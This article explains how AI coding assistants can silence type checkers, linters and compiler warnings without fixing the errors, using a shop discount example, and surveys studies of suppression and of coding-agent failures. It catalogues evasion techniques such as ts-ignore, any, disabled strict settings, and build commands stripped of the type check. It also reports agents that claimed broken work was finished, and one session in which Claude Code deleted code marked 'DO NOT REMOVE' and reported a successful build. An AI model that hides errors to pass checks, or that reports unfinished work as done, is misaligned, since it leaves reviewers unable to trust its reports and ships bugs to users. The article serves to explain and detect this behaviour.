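# How AI coding assistants suppress type checks, linter rules and compiler warnings to make code pass

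## What do static checks catch, and when is it right to switch one off?

AI coding assistants are programs that use large language models to write and change source code. Some only propose a few lines at a time. Others, called coding agents, edit files and run commands in a loop until the task looks finished. Most serious software projects check new code automatically before accepting it, and some of these checks, called static checks, read the code without running it. When a static check reports a problem, a programmer or an assistant can correct the code. Either can also silence the report without fixing the problem, by making the tool ignore the line, loosening the rule, or turning the check off for the whole project.

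Developers complain that coding assistants sometimes silence a static checker instead of fixing the error it reported. A change that makes a report disappear without removing its cause is called a suppression. People wrote suppressions long before coding assistants did, often for good reasons, so finding one does not prove that anyone did anything wrong. Judging a suppression requires some knowledge of what the tool was checking and how reliable its reports are.

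### Type checkers, linters and compiler warnings

A static check is any automatic inspection of source code that does not run it, and a single message from one is a diagnostic.

Types are labels that record what sort of value a variable may hold, such as a number, a piece of text or a list of orders. A type checker follows values through a program and reports each place where a value of one type reaches code that needs another. TypeScript adds types to JavaScript, the language of web pages, and comes with its own checker. Python programmers can also add types and run a separate checker such as mypy.

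A linter checks code for patterns that are faulty, risky or merely untidy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study*, collected all 1,551 rules of five popular Python tools and sorted them by hand. They found that 726 recommend better practice and 383 concern style, such as a ban on naming a variable "l", which is easy to misread. The remaining 442 look for probable mistakes, such as a loop that adds or removes items in the list it is stepping through, or a condition that requires something to be true and false at once. So about 70% of the rules have little direct bearing on whether a program gives right answers. In Mypy, by contrast, which the study counts as a linter, 47 of the 70 rules concern objects that the code declares or uses wrongly.

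A compiler translates source code into something a computer can run. If the code breaks the rules of the language, the compiler normally reports an error and produces nothing. If the code is legal but suspicious (a variable that nothing reads, a conversion that may lose digits), it prints a warning and continues. TypeScript's compiler is also its type checker, and by default it produces runnable JavaScript even after reporting type errors.

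### A missing discount

Take a small function from an online shop, which works out the price of an item that costs 100.

```ts
interface Order {
  discount?: number;
}

function finalPrice(order: Order): number {
  return 100 - order.discount;
}
```

The question mark makes the discount optional. With strict settings, the checker flags the subtraction with the message `'order.discount' is possibly 'undefined'`, where undefined is JavaScript's value for something missing. Beginners see this message early. The tutorial Taming TypeScript triggers it with an optional discount code, and Schulz, who writes about TypeScript, gets an older wording of it from an optional function argument with strictNullChecks turned on.

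If nobody acts on the message, the program still runs. JavaScript subtracts undefined from 100 and produces NaN ("not a number") instead of crashing. Any sum that includes the result also comes out as NaN, so the first visible sign may be an invoice with a nonsensical total, far from the line that caused it.

The right repair depends on what a missing discount means. If it means no discount, the function should use 0 and return 100. If it means the customer gets a standard rate, the function has to look that rate up. If every order ought to have a discount by this stage, a mistake elsewhere caused the gap and the function should stop with an error. TypeScript's official documentation page *Exact Optional Properties* gives an example in which absence has its own meaning: a colour setting can be "dark" or "light", and if it is missing, the program should follow the system. The subtraction doesn't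 show which meaning applies to the shop. Using 0 satisfies the checker in every case, but gives the right price only if a missing discount means no discount.

The same function shows how static checks differ from tests. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test with a discount of 20 passes because the function returns 80 as expected, but the bug stays hidden until someone tests an order with no discount. The checker finds it without such a test because it checks the code against every value the type allows. However, if the programmer had typed a plus sign instead of a minus, the checker would report nothing, since adding two numbers also gives a number, while the test would fail with a result of 120.

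Researchers usually measure how many real bugs type checking catches by taking known bugs, adding types to the faulty code and seeing what the checker reports. Gao and colleagues did this with 400 JavaScript bugs, and the checkers detected 60. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026) cites this result as a sign that the checkers were not particularly effective. *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (Nsofor and Greenman, 2025) cites it, along with a similar experiment by Khan and colleagues on 400 Python bugs, as evidence that types could have caught at least 15% of the bugs. It also cites Xu and colleagues, who found that three checkers together detected 35% of 40 Python bugs in the original code and 72% after the researchers added types, though 40 bugs is a small sample. Bugs from public repositories are the ones that everybody missed, so these figures leave out the mistakes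 that a checker reports while the programmer is still typing. The 15% therefore probably understates how much a checker helps someone who is writing code.

*From Logic to Toolchains* (Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner, 2026) classified 633 bugs from 16 TypeScript projects, which already use types. Build tools and configuration accounted for over a quarter of the bugs, type errors for about 12%, and crashes at run time for about 1%. Tang and colleagues credit types with the rarity of crashes. This is plausible but not firmly established, because they compare their projects with older JavaScript studies that sorted bugs into different categories. They trace the remaining type errors largely to missing annotations, unsafe conversions and the type `any`, which is compatible with everything. Several of these are places where a programmer had told the checker to skip the check.

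### How a list of messages becomes pass or fail

Diagnostics block new code only if the project makes them a gate, a check that must pass before the code can join the main version. The gate is usually part of continuous integration, a service that runs the project's checks whenever someone submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes.

Every command-line tool finishes with an exit code, which is 0 for success and another number for failure. The service runs the type checker, the linter and the tests, and blocks the change if any of them returns a code other than 0. ESLint, a widely used linter for JavaScript and TypeScript, lets a project choose which rules can block a change. Violating a rule set to "error" produces exit code 1, while violating a rule set to "warn" only prints a message. ESLint's documentation suggests "warn" for rules that a project is still introducing and for rules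 that cannot detect a problem with certainty.

A checker returns exit code 0 whether a programmer fixes twenty errors or hides them, so both changes pass. A person or another tool has to look at the change itself to tell which happened.

### Why every tool has an off switch

A false positive is a warning or error reported on correct code. Static checks cannot avoid false positives altogether, because the text of a program does not always show what might happen when it runs. A tool that reports only the faults it can prove will miss real ones (false negatives), while a tool that also reports possible faults will flag some correct code. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) identifies both problems as limits on such tools in practice. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) cites earlier work that estimates false positives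 at 18% to 86% of all warnings, depending on the tool.

The discount function could produce a false alarm. If another part of the shop's program has already removed every order without a discount before it calls `finalPrice`, the subtraction is safe, but the checker still reports an error because the type marks the discount as optional. The best fix would be to change the type so that the function accepts only orders with a discount. A comment that turns off the check for that one line and gives the reason would be defensible. ESLint allows such explanations in its disabling comments, and Microsoft (2025), announcing changes to its C++ analysis tool, accepted that large projects sometimes need to suppress warnings but asked that they do it "in a clear and auditable way".

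Libraries cause a different problem. Nearly every program relies on them, and if a library has no types, the checker has nothing to compare against. Mypy accepts type stubs, which are files that declare the types of a library's functions without changing the library, but often nobody has written them. Yang and colleagues found that the most common mypy option, set in 49.2% of the 1,086 projects that used the tool, was `ignore_missing_imports`, which stops mypy reporting libraries whose types it cannot find. This relaxes the check for the whole project, but there may be no practical alternative for a library without types.

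An old codebase is another case where switching off a check can be right. A team that runs an analyzer for the first time on ten years of code may get thousands of diagnostics, too many to fix before doing other work. *Baselining analysis results (suppressing warnings for existing code)* (2026), a manual page for the commercial analyzer PVS-Studio, describes the usual compromise: silence every warning on the existing code, apply the checks to new code, and return to the old warnings later. Projects also tend to add types gradually. *Type Hints in Python Libraries and Frameworks* (2026) traced type annotations through the history of Python libraries and found that 84.2% of the events were additions and 4.5% were removals. A check that required complete types in every file would be useless to a project halfway through that process.

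Nsofor and Greenman studied Python's type Any, one of the ways to opt out of type checking that make gradual adoption possible. The checker accepts a value of type Any anywhere and allows any operation on it. The researchers found 28,478 occurrences of Any in 221 projects that use mypy, around 130 per project. One of them read over 5,000 annotations in ten large projects, and the other read a smaller sample from thirty. They traced doubtful cases back to the source code and sorted the uses into eight patterns. The study is still in progress, and the patterns come from reading code rather than asking the people who wrote it.

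Several of the patterns come from limits in the type system. Programs often keep mixed information in one dictionary, a table that might hold a number under "price" and text under "name". The ordinary dictionary type cannot give each entry its own type, so programmers fall back on Any for the values; the study counted 6,831 signatures of this kind. Wrapper functions, which take a function and return a modified version of it, are also hard to describe, and the search found 906 candidates. Python has special types that cover part of both cases, such as TypedDict for dictionaries whose entries are known beforehand, so some of these uses of Any were avoidable.

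In other patterns, a precise type was available. Some methods returned the object they belonged to and declared the result as Any, although mypy has supported an exact type for this, Self, since version 1.0. One project had a function that always raised an error and declared its result as Any, where Python's Never type fits exactly. Nsofor and Greenman think that some of these Anys survive because nobody knew of the better type, or because the code is older than it. Most of them are harmless enough, but a patient reviewer would still want them removed.

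### What human programmers silence, and why

Judging assistants requires a baseline for people. In configuration files, people mainly switch off rules that are matters of taste. Yang and colleagues examined the settings of 3,094 Python projects and found that 76.0% of those using the linter Pylint disabled some rules by name, and 59.4% of those using Ruff, another linter, had a list of rules to ignore. Ruff users most often ignored the rule that limits line length. By contrast, the five most commonly disabled rules of mypy, a type checker, were off in only 2.9% of the projects using it.

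In *To Type or Not to Type?*, Bogner and Merkel (2022) ran ESLint over 305 TypeScript projects and found 79,735 uses of `any`, an average of one for every 100 lines of code.

The study by Liargkovas and colleagues went furthest in looking for the reasons developers suppress warnings, which counts alone cannot show. The researchers looked for Java projects that used FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs, tools that search Java programs for likely bugs. They started from a large catalogue of GitHub repositories, ranked the Java projects by how closely each resembled the work of an established organisation, and downloaded them in that order until 100 in a row used neither tool. Of the 12,720 projects they downloaded, 1,425 used at least one of the two.

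Programmers suppressed warnings either by listing them in a project's filter file or by annotating a particular class, method or field. The researchers extracted both kinds with pattern searches and split broad entries into single bug patterns. This gave 8,298 suppressions from filter files in 168 projects and 2,943 from annotations in 91, so most of the 1,425 projects had none. The researchers then drew random samples of 368 filter entries and 340 annotations. Two of them independently read each suppression with the code it covered and assigned it a reason. They agreed on 84% of the filter entries and 91% of the annotations before discussing the rest.

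| Reason for the suppression | Filter files (368) | Annotations (340) |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 17 (5%) | 15 (4%) |
| Technical debt | 101 (27%) | 116 (34%) |
| Wrong assumption by the tool | 148 (40%) | 115 (34%) |
| Test code | 25 (7%) | 55 (16%) |
| Outside the scope of the analysis | 77 (21%) | 39 (11%) |

The published table gives 101 for technical debt among the annotations, which cannot be right. The two subcategories, 96 and 20, add up to 116, which also matches the column total of 340 and the printed share of 34%. The 101 looks like a copy of the neighbouring figure. The paper's discussion also gives 13% for false positives at one point, but the table gives 4 to 5% and includes the counts behind that figure.

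Technical debt here means a correct warning that the programmer suppressed anyway. Most of this debt among the annotations was short-term, because the researchers judged 96 of the 116 warnings easy to fix. Between a quarter and a third of these human suppressions left a real problem in place, which is what people accuse coding assistants of doing.

The share of false positives is tiny partly because Liargkovas and colleagues counted only cases where the tool misidentified the code. If the tool correctly recognised a pattern that did no harm in that place, they filed the case under wrong assumptions. For example, FindBugs warns about a class that defines how to compare two objects for equality but not the matching hash code, a number that some data structures use to find objects. Sometimes that omission is harmless. Many programmers would call the warning a false positive, and a good many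 of these cases are false positives if the term means a diagnostic on correct code. The two categories add up to 45% for filter files and 38% for annotations. These figures are upper bounds on the share of false positives in that broader sense, because the wrong-assumptions category also included warnings whose suggested fix was more trouble than it was worth.

In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted 7,357 suppression comments in 46 popular Python projects that use Pylint, or 1.1 per 1,000 lines. Fourteen of the projects had none, and one had 3,200. Over a third of the comments suppressed warnings about conventions such as naming, and 10.4% suppressed warnings about run-time errors and bugs.

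Hu and colleagues read commit messages and wrote to developers to find out why they suppress warnings, and added explanations from student projects in Java and JavaScript. Across the whole collection, false positives were the most common reason, at 34.4%. That share depends heavily on the student projects, where a single fault in one tool's handling of JavaScript produced 51 of the 158 false positives. In the Python projects alone, 63 of 206 suppressed warnings (31%) were false positives. Another 100 were warnings that developers understood and chose not to act on, mostly because they preferred their own conventions, and in 26 cases because the fix seemed like too much work for too little gain. The 31% is far above the 4 to 5% in the Java study, but Hu and colleagues counted as false positives many cases that the Java study would have classed as wrong assumptions. The Java study's two categories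 together account for 38 to 45%, which is much closer to 31%. The Python explanations come from only 33 commits, so the Python figures are weak evidence.

Hu and colleagues also found that many suppressions do nothing. In ten of the Python projects, they matched every suppression with the warnings it currently hid, and 952 of 1,873 (50.8%) hid none. Usually somebody had fixed the code and forgotten to delete the comment. In 99 cases Pylint's developers had renamed the rule, and the comment still used the old name. The share ranged from 3 of 104 in one project to 136 of 138 in another, but leaving out the latter only lowers the total to 47%. Hu and colleagues wrote that only Pylint could report such leftovers, but mypy also has an option for it, which Yang and colleagues found in 35.6% of mypy projects. *RFR* (Joelsson, 2025), a message on the Java developers' mailing list, quotes a proposal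 by Archie Cobbs for a compiler warning that would do the same for Java.

A suppression stays in force as the code changes, so even one that is useless today or was justified when written can hide later errors. The number of suppressions in the ten projects tended to rise over the years, and some comments were still there after eight. Hu and colleagues found 59 cases in which an existing suppression later hid new warnings, six of them involving suppressions that had been hiding nothing. In one case, a comment at the top of a test file covered three warnings when it was added and later hid 56 more, the nearest of them 264 lines further down. In 36 of the 59 cases, the person who edited the file when the new warnings appeared had not added the suppression.

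## How does an assistant make a check pass without fixing the error?

A coding agent that runs the type checker on the discount function gets the message about a possibly undefined value and a nonzero exit code. Fixing the error requires knowing what a missing discount means for the shop. Removing the message takes a few keystrokes, and TypeScript offers many ways to do it. Some affect one line and others the whole project, and some are much easier for a reviewer to spot.

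TypeScript removes all types when it produces JavaScript, so adding a comment to the function or loosening its types doesn't change how the program runs. An order without a discount still produces NaN. The edits do change what the checker computes, and therefore which later mistakes it can still report.

### A comment on one line

The plainest form is a suppression comment.

```ts
function finalPrice(order: Order): number {
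  // @ts-ignore
  return 100 - order.discount;
}
```

The checker still analyses the line and finds the same error, but leaves it out of the report, along with any other error that starts there. The checker still protects code elsewhere that calls the function, because the function still returns a number.

The comment doesn't name the error it is meant to hide, so it also hides later ones. Suppose a programmer renames the property from `discount` to `rebate` in the interface but overlooks this function. The checker would normally report that `discount` does not exist. With the comment in place it reports nothing, and now every order comes out as NaN, including those with a rebate.

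TypeScript has a second comment, `@ts-expect-error`, which hides errors in the same way but causes an error if the next line has none. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 3.9* (2020) introduced it mainly for tests that pass a wrong value on purpose, such as a test that passes two numbers to a function that takes two strings, to confirm that it rejects them. In the shop example, if someone made the discount required, the subtraction would become correct and the checker would report "Unused '@ts-expect-error' directive". An `@ts-ignore` would stay unnoticed and could later hide a different error. In the renaming example, `@ts-expect-error` is no better, because it accepts any error and the line still contains one, though not the original one.

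Goldberg, who wrote `@ts-expect-error`, describes `@ts-ignore` as a last resort for the rare cases where TypeScript's error is itself wrong. Microsoft was less strict, suggesting `@ts-ignore` for large projects where new errors have no clear owner, for code that must compile under two versions of TypeScript when only one reports the error, and for people who don't have time to choose between the two directives.

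Python's mypy lets the comment name the error.

```python
@dataclass
class Order:
    discount: int | None = None

def final_price(order: Order) -> int:
    return 100 - order.discount  # type: ignore[operator]
```

Mypy's error code `operator` covers operations that the types do not support, such as subtracting a value that may be None, Python's marker for a missing value. After the renaming, mypy would still report the missing attribute, because that error has a different code. A bare `# type: ignore` would hide both errors. Unlike JavaScript, Python raises an error when it subtracts None from 100, so the program stops at the faulty line instead of passing on a bad number.

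Naming the error code also helps anyone who audits the comments later, because they can search for a specific kind of error, which bare comments don't allow. Nsofor and Greenman searched their 221 Python projects for `# type: ignore[override]`, which lets a class replace an inherited method with an incompatible one, and found 652. Their script located the original method for 146 of these, and in 118 cases the two versions had different argument types.

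Linters have their own suppression comments. `# noqa` silences Python linters such as Ruff on the line where it appears, and `// eslint-disable-next-line` silences ESLint on the next line. Both can name a rule to silence, and both silence every rule if they don't name one. Neither affects a type checker, so neither would remove the discount error. An assistant can use them when the code that satisfies the type checker breaks a linter rule.

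### A weaker type

A single exclamation mark also removes the discount error.

```ts
return 100 - order.discount!;
```

The `!` in `order.discount!` is a non-null assertion. It removes `null` and `undefined` from the type of the value before it, so the checker treats the discount as a plain number. It hides less than `@ts-ignore`, because the checker would still report an error if the `discount` property were renamed. But if the programmer stores the result with `const discount = order.discount!`, the checker also treats every later use of that variable as a number.

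Compare a version that tests the value:

```ts
if (order.discount === undefined) {
  throw new Error("Order has no discount");
}
return 100 - order.discount;
```

After the `if`, the checker also treats the discount as a number, correctly, because the program stops when the value is missing. The exclamation mark makes the checker do the same without the test. It shouldn't change how the program runs, and TypeScript 3.9 fixed a case where it did. Combining it with optional chaining, which reads a property only if the object exists, could make the program crash on a missing object, the kind of crash optional chaining is supposed to prevent.

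Some projects use a lint rule that forbids non-null assertions. An assistant can get past that as well, at the price of a second suppression for the same error:

```ts
// eslint-disable-next-line @typescript-eslint/no-non-null-assertion
return 100 - order.discount!;
```

A type assertion, written `order.discount as number`, also suppresses the error here. TypeScript rejects assertions between types that have nothing in common, such as text and numbers, but its error message includes a workaround, which is to convert the value to `unknown` first. Any value can be given the type `unknown`, and a second assertion can then give it any other type. Suppose the shop stores a delivery fee as text.

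```ts
const fee = "20" as unknown as number;
const total = 100 + fee;
```

The checker computes that `total` is a number. When the program runs, JavaScript joins the two values as text, and the total is "10020".

A larger share of the code goes unchecked if the assistant changes the type of the order itself.

```ts
function finalPrice(order: any): number {
  return 100 - order.discount;
}
```

With `any`, the checker accepts every use of `order` inside the function, so it would miss the renamed property. It also accepts every argument, so a call such as `finalPrice("hello")` passes the check and returns NaN. The checker still treats the result as a number because the function declares that return type. If the assistant had also written `any` as the return type, the checker would accept any use of the price in other code too. Python's `Any` works the same way. In a similar example from Nsofor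 and Greenman, a function called `get_discount` is declared to return a whole number but multiplies a price by 0.15, which normally gives a fraction. mypy does not report the mismatch because the price comes from a dictionary with values of type `Any`.

An assistant can get much the same result without writing `any`, by replacing the precise description of an order with a broad one.

```ts
type Order = Record<string, number>;
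```

An assistant can change the type of `order` to a table that holds a number under any name. By default, TypeScript then assumes that every name is present, so it treats `order.discount` as a number and the code that reads it passes unchanged. `order.rebate` or a misspelling would pass too. Widening a short list of allowed words to any string has a similar but smaller effect. If a colour setting accepts any string instead of only "dark" or "light", the checker no longer catches the typo "drak". Changes like these are hard to recognise as suppressions because a programmer may have good reasons to want a flexible type.

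An assistant can also delete type annotations. Mypy treats everything in an unannotated function as Any and, by default, does not check the function's body. Removing the annotations from `final_price` therefore clears the error and makes the code look simpler.

Lee, Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, class `any`, type assertions and non-null assertions as anti-patterns because they bypass compile-time checks, and found more of these constructs in pull requests by coding agents than in those by people. Not all of them hide an error. In *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, da Mota (2026) gave the same written request three times to each of three app generators, Lovable, v0 and Replit, and examined the nine resulting projects with SonarQube, a commercial analysis tool. One of the two rules that Replit's code broke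 most noticeably was against redundant casts and non-null assertions, which change nothing because the value already has the right type. A redundant non-null assertion (`!`) is harmless when the assistant writes it, but if somebody later makes the property it follows optional, it hides the new error, as an outdated suppression comment would.

### A switch for the whole file

A `// @ts-nocheck` comment at the top of a TypeScript file stops the checker reporting type errors anywhere in that file, though syntax errors still appear. Other files keep some protection, because the checker can still compare their calls to a function in the file, such as `finalPrice`, with its signature. Strapi, which makes software for managing website content, considers the comment reasonable for generated files and for large amounts of old JavaScript that nobody has typed yet. It objects to habitual use because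 one such comment "silently removes checking from every future change" to the file.

ESLint's equivalent is `/* eslint-disable */`, which applies from where it appears to the end of the file or to the next `eslint-enable` comment. It can also name particular rules, as in `/* eslint-disable no-unused-vars */`, which suppresses much less than the bare form.

In mypy, a `# type: ignore` comment at the end of a line suppresses errors on that line, but on a line of its own at the top of the file, before any code, it suppresses errors in the whole file. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of the one-line kind could easily miss the difference.

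C and C++ compilers accept similar instructions, called pragmas. In Microsoft's compiler, `#pragma warning(disable: 4244)` turns off the warning about conversions that may lose data, such as storing a price with decimals as a whole number. The pragma applies from that line onwards. If it is in a header, a file that other source files copy in, it also applies to the rest of every file that includes the header.

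### Settings for the whole project

TypeScript reads its settings from a file called `tsconfig.json`. One line there removes the discount error without any edit to the function.

```json
{
  "compilerOptions": {
    "strictNullChecks": false
  }
}
```

With strict null checks turned off, the checker ignores null and undefined when it compares types, so an optional number counts as a number everywhere in the project. This hides other errors along with the original one. Suppose a page looks up an order by its id and passes the result straight to `finalPrice`. If no order has that id, the lookup returns undefined, and the program crashes when it tries to read a discount from it. The checker would report that call if strict null checks were on.

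Setting `strict` to false in a TypeScript project's configuration switches off a whole family of checks, except those the project has turned on separately. TypeScript's *TSConfig Reference* gives the default for one of these checks as "true if strict; false otherwise", and the same pattern applies to `strictNullChecks` and to `noImplicitAny`, which reports parameters that have no type. With `noImplicitAny` off, the compiler accepts `function finalPrice(order)` and gives `order` the type `any`. A reviewer who searches the change for `any` won't find this, because the word doesn't appear in the code. Strapi describes a configuration with all three options set to false as legitimate for a project in the middle of a migration, provided the team understands what it has turned off.

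If an assistant relaxes the settings so that null errors disappear, the checker reports as unused every `@ts-expect-error` comment that was suppressing one, which makes the change easier to notice. The checker does not report unused `@ts-ignore` comments.

The option `skipLibCheck` is milder. It turns off type checking for declaration files, which describe the types of code stored elsewhere, usually in libraries. TypeScript's *skipLibCheck* page describes it as a way to save time "at the expense of type-system accuracy", for instance when two libraries define the same type differently. It would not hide the error in the discount function, because that error is in ordinary code, which the compiler still checks. If a project has its own declaration files, the compiler stops checking those too.

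Excluding a file from a TypeScript or mypy check doesn't work if another checked file imports it. TypeScript's `exclude` list only limits which files the compiler collects by itself, so if the checkout page imports the excluded price file, the compiler still checks it. Mypy also checks excluded files that are imported, so to silence its errors in one module, an assistant has to set `ignore_errors` for that module instead. ESLint checks each file it receives separately, so its ignore list does take a file out of the check.

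An assistant can also change a rule from "error" to "warn" or "off" in the linter's settings. Tools that let a team tolerate warnings in its old code often keep them in a list called a baseline. If the assistant regenerates the baseline after writing new code, the tool adds the new errors to it, and the diff shows only a few extra entries in a long machine-written file.

Build frameworks have their own settings for ignoring errors. Next.js, a popular framework for web applications, does not finish a build if it finds type errors, unless the project sets `ignoreBuildErrors` to true. According to Next.js' *typescript* page, this option skips the type check, so the errors do not reach the log. The page warns that this "can be very dangerous" unless the team checks types elsewhere. Next.js 15 also stopped the build on lint errors, unless the project set `ignoreDuringBuilds`. Newer versions no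 longer lint during the build and reject the setting. Iceyy, a user of the app generator v0, posted a build log on a support forum with the resulting warning that the `eslint` key "is no longer supported".

### A different command

The gate only sees the exit code of whatever command the project runs. Many web projects define a build command like this one in a file called `package.json`:

```json
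"build": "tsc && vite build"
```

The first half, `tsc`, is the TypeScript compiler. The second half, Vite, packs the files for the browser and removes the types without checking them. The `&&` runs Vite only if `tsc` returned 0. An assistant that deletes `tsc &&` gets a working build with the discount error still in it. Replacing `&&` with a semicolon has the same result, because Vite then runs regardless of what `tsc` returned. Writing `tsc || true` makes the first half always count as a success. The last two variants still print every error, but the build succeeds anyway.

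By default, the TypeScript compiler still writes JavaScript when it finds errors, which makes it easier for an assistant to leave them unfixed. TypeScript's *noEmitOnError* page explains that this lets developers see the effect of a change before they have resolved every error. A team that wants type errors to stop the output has to turn on *noEmitOnError*.

Swapping one program for another can look even more innocent than changing an operator. A package on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, works like `tsc` but skips type checking, and its exit code reflects only syntax errors. According to its description, many TypeScript tools, including programs that run tests, have an option to skip the check. People mostly use these options for speed, and they do no harm if another step checks the types. In *The compiler and runtime*, Copes recommends running `tsc --noEmit` as a separate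 step in continuous integration. He mentions teams that learned the difference this makes when a change broke twenty places in the code and the site went live anyway.

In GitHub's continuous integration service, the line `continue-on-error: true` lets a job continue and pass after a step fails. Many projects also run checks on the programmer's own computer before each commit, which records a change in the project's history. The option `--no-verify` skips those checks and, unlike every other form of suppression, leaves no trace in the code, the settings or the history. If the same checks run again on the server, skipping them only postpones the failure.

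### Projects that start with the check switched off

Sometimes an assistant doesn't need to suppress an error because the project comes with the check already disabled. GitHub Spark is one confirmed case. In *Using GitHub Spark to reverse engineer GitHub Spark*, Willison (2025) describes Spark, then in public preview, as GitHub's version of a tool that turns a written request into a working web app. He also posted a terminal log of his attempt to build a Spark project on his own computer. The project's build command was `tsc -b --noCheck && vite build`. The `--noCheck` option makes the compiler skip type checking, so the discount function would pass this build unchanged.

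The project in the log is named `spark-template`. Ecosyste.ms' *github/spark-template*, an entry in an index of open-source software, lists a repository of that name under GitHub's own account. The setting therefore probably came from the template that GitHub's developers wrote rather than from the model that generated the app. The log dates from July 2025, and GitHub was still changing the repository in January 2026, so newer projects may have a different command.

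The rest of the log shows how such a default affects an agent's work. Willison asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find out why the build had failed. One cause was a package made by GitHub that is not in the public registry. Claude Code deleted the package from the project, along with an import and two plugins below a comment that read "DO NOT REMOVE", and then reported a successful build. It was sensible to try removing a package that nobody could install, but the successful build is no evidence that the remaining code fits together, because no step had checked the types.

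### The same moves in other languages

Whether an assistant can silence the discount error, and what happens afterwards, depends largely on the language. In Rust, an optional discount has the type `Option<i32>`, and code that subtracts it from 100 doesn't compile. The `#[allow]` attribute can silence warnings from the compiler and from Clippy, the standard Rust linter, but not type errors, so the assistant has to write code that handles the missing value. The quickest choice is `.unwrap()`, which extracts the number and stops the program if there is none. Another is `.unwrap_or(0)`, which treats a missing discount as 0.

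When the discount is an `Integer` that may be missing, Java's standard compiler accepts the subtraction without a warning, and the program throws an exception at that line if the discount is missing. In Go, a plain whole-number field that nobody has filled in contains 0, so the customer pays the full price. Go's compiler has no warnings. It treats a variable that the program never reads as an error, and the usual way to suppress the error is to assign the variable to `_`, which discards the value. Haskell behaves much like Rust here, except that the option `-fdefer-type-errors` turns type errors into warnings, and the program then throws an exception only if it reaches the faulty expression.

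| Language | Change | What it covers | What the diff shows | Can a tool report it as unneeded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | `// @ts-ignore` | Errors that start on the next line | Comment beside the code | No |
| TypeScript | `// @ts-expect-error` | Errors that start on the next line | Comment beside the code | Yes, always |
| TypeScript | `x!` or `x as number` | One value and its later uses | One character or two words | Yes, with some linters |
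| TypeScript | `"strictNullChecks": false` | Whole project | One line in a settings file | No |
| Python | `# type: ignore[operator]` | One kind of error on one line | Comment at the end of the line | Yes, with mypy's `warn_unused_ignores` |
| Python | `# noqa: E501` | One lint rule on one line | Comment at the end of the line | Yes, with Ruff's rule RUF100 |
| Python | `cast(int, x)` | One value and its later uses | A function call | Yes, with mypy's `warn_redundant_casts` |
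| Python | `ignore_errors = true` | One module or the whole project | One line in a settings file | No |
| Java | `@SuppressWarnings("unchecked")` | One variable, method or class | Annotation above the declaration | Yes, with Eclipse's compiler |
| Java | `(Integer) x` | One value, tested at run time | A cast in ordinary code | Yes, with `-Xlint:cast` |
| Rust | `#[allow(dead_code)]` | The item that follows | Attribute above the item | No |
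| Rust | `#[expect(dead_code)]` | The item that follows | Attribute above the item | Yes, always |
| Rust | `x.unwrap()` | One value, tested at run time | A method call | In some cases, with Clippy |
| Go | `_ = x` | One value | An ordinary assignment | No |
| Go | `//nolint:errcheck` | One line, or the block that starts there | Comment beside the code | Yes, with the linter nolintlint |
| Haskell | `{-# OPTIONS_GHC -Wno-incomplete-patterns #-}` | One file | Line at the top of the file | No |
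| Haskell | `-fdefer-type-errors` | One file or the whole project | Line at the top of the file or in the build settings | No |

Workarounds for the type system in Java and Rust include a runtime check, so a wrong assumption usually stops the program near its source. TypeScript's assertions and Python's `cast` don't, so a wrong value can pass through other code before anyone notices it. The same shortcut can therefore do more harm in TypeScript than in Rust, although the diffs look about equally small.

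## How often do developers report it?

No published survey seems to give a figure for how often coding assistants suppress static checks. Press coverage of the large annual surveys describes broader problems. TechSpot, covering the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, describes complaints about almost-right code with bugs that take hours to untangle. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, citing a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by Google's DORA research team, reports that developers work longer hours and fix more problems after code goes live. A hidden type error could contribute to either complaint, but so could many other mistakes.

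A smaller survey asked about more closely related problems. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 people who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). 41% said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% said they often got output that was plausible but wrong. Both categories would include an agent that hides a type error and reports a clean build, but they also include other failures, such as misunderstanding a formula. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and a paid panel, and wanted a range of practices rather than a representative sample, so the percentages can't be generalized to all developers.

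### Evidence from recorded sessions

Recorded conversations don't rely on developers' memories. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents from 1,639 public code repositories. (This is a different team from the one that classified TypeScript bugs.) Most sessions came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, and the rest from an early release of SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers agreed to log publicly. About 12,000 sessions were in a code editor and about 8,300 on the command line, where developers usually hand over larger tasks.

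The researchers looked for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant, and the developer objected in the chat. The language model GPT-5.4 read each full session and wrote 29,896 records of such episodes, with supporting quotations. Many were unfounded because the model had objected to the agent's conduct when the developer had not, or had blamed the agent for something that could not be confirmed from the log. In a second pass, the model checked each record against its quotations and kept 16,118.

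Two of the researchers' annotators then checked 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them genuine. They also read 30 sessions for missed episodes and gave the extraction an average of 1.77 out of 2 for completeness. The model's labels for episode type matched those of human experts in 84 of 100 sampled episodes, which is accurate enough to estimate broad proportions but not to support fine distinctions.

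In the largest class, with 38.33% of the episodes, the agent broke an explicit instruction from the developer. In 22.58%, the agent reported its own work inaccurately, for example by claiming that a failed deployment had succeeded. An episode could belong to both classes.

Suppression against a project's rules would belong in the largest class, violations of explicit constraints, because the classification instructions count prohibitions as explicit constraints. For example, a developer might tell an agent never to use `any`, then complain when the agent types the order in the discount function as `any`. If the agent had also said that the error was fixed, the episode could count as an inaccurate self-report too. Over a quarter of the inaccurate self-reports, about 1,000 episodes, also involved a broken constraint, and a suppression that the agent presented as a fix would fit best in that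 group.

But these figures don't show how often assistants suppress checks, because the class also includes agents that kept asking for confirmation after the developer told them to stop, ignored a to-do list, or changed cloud infrastructure without permission. Tang and colleagues did not label suppressions separately.

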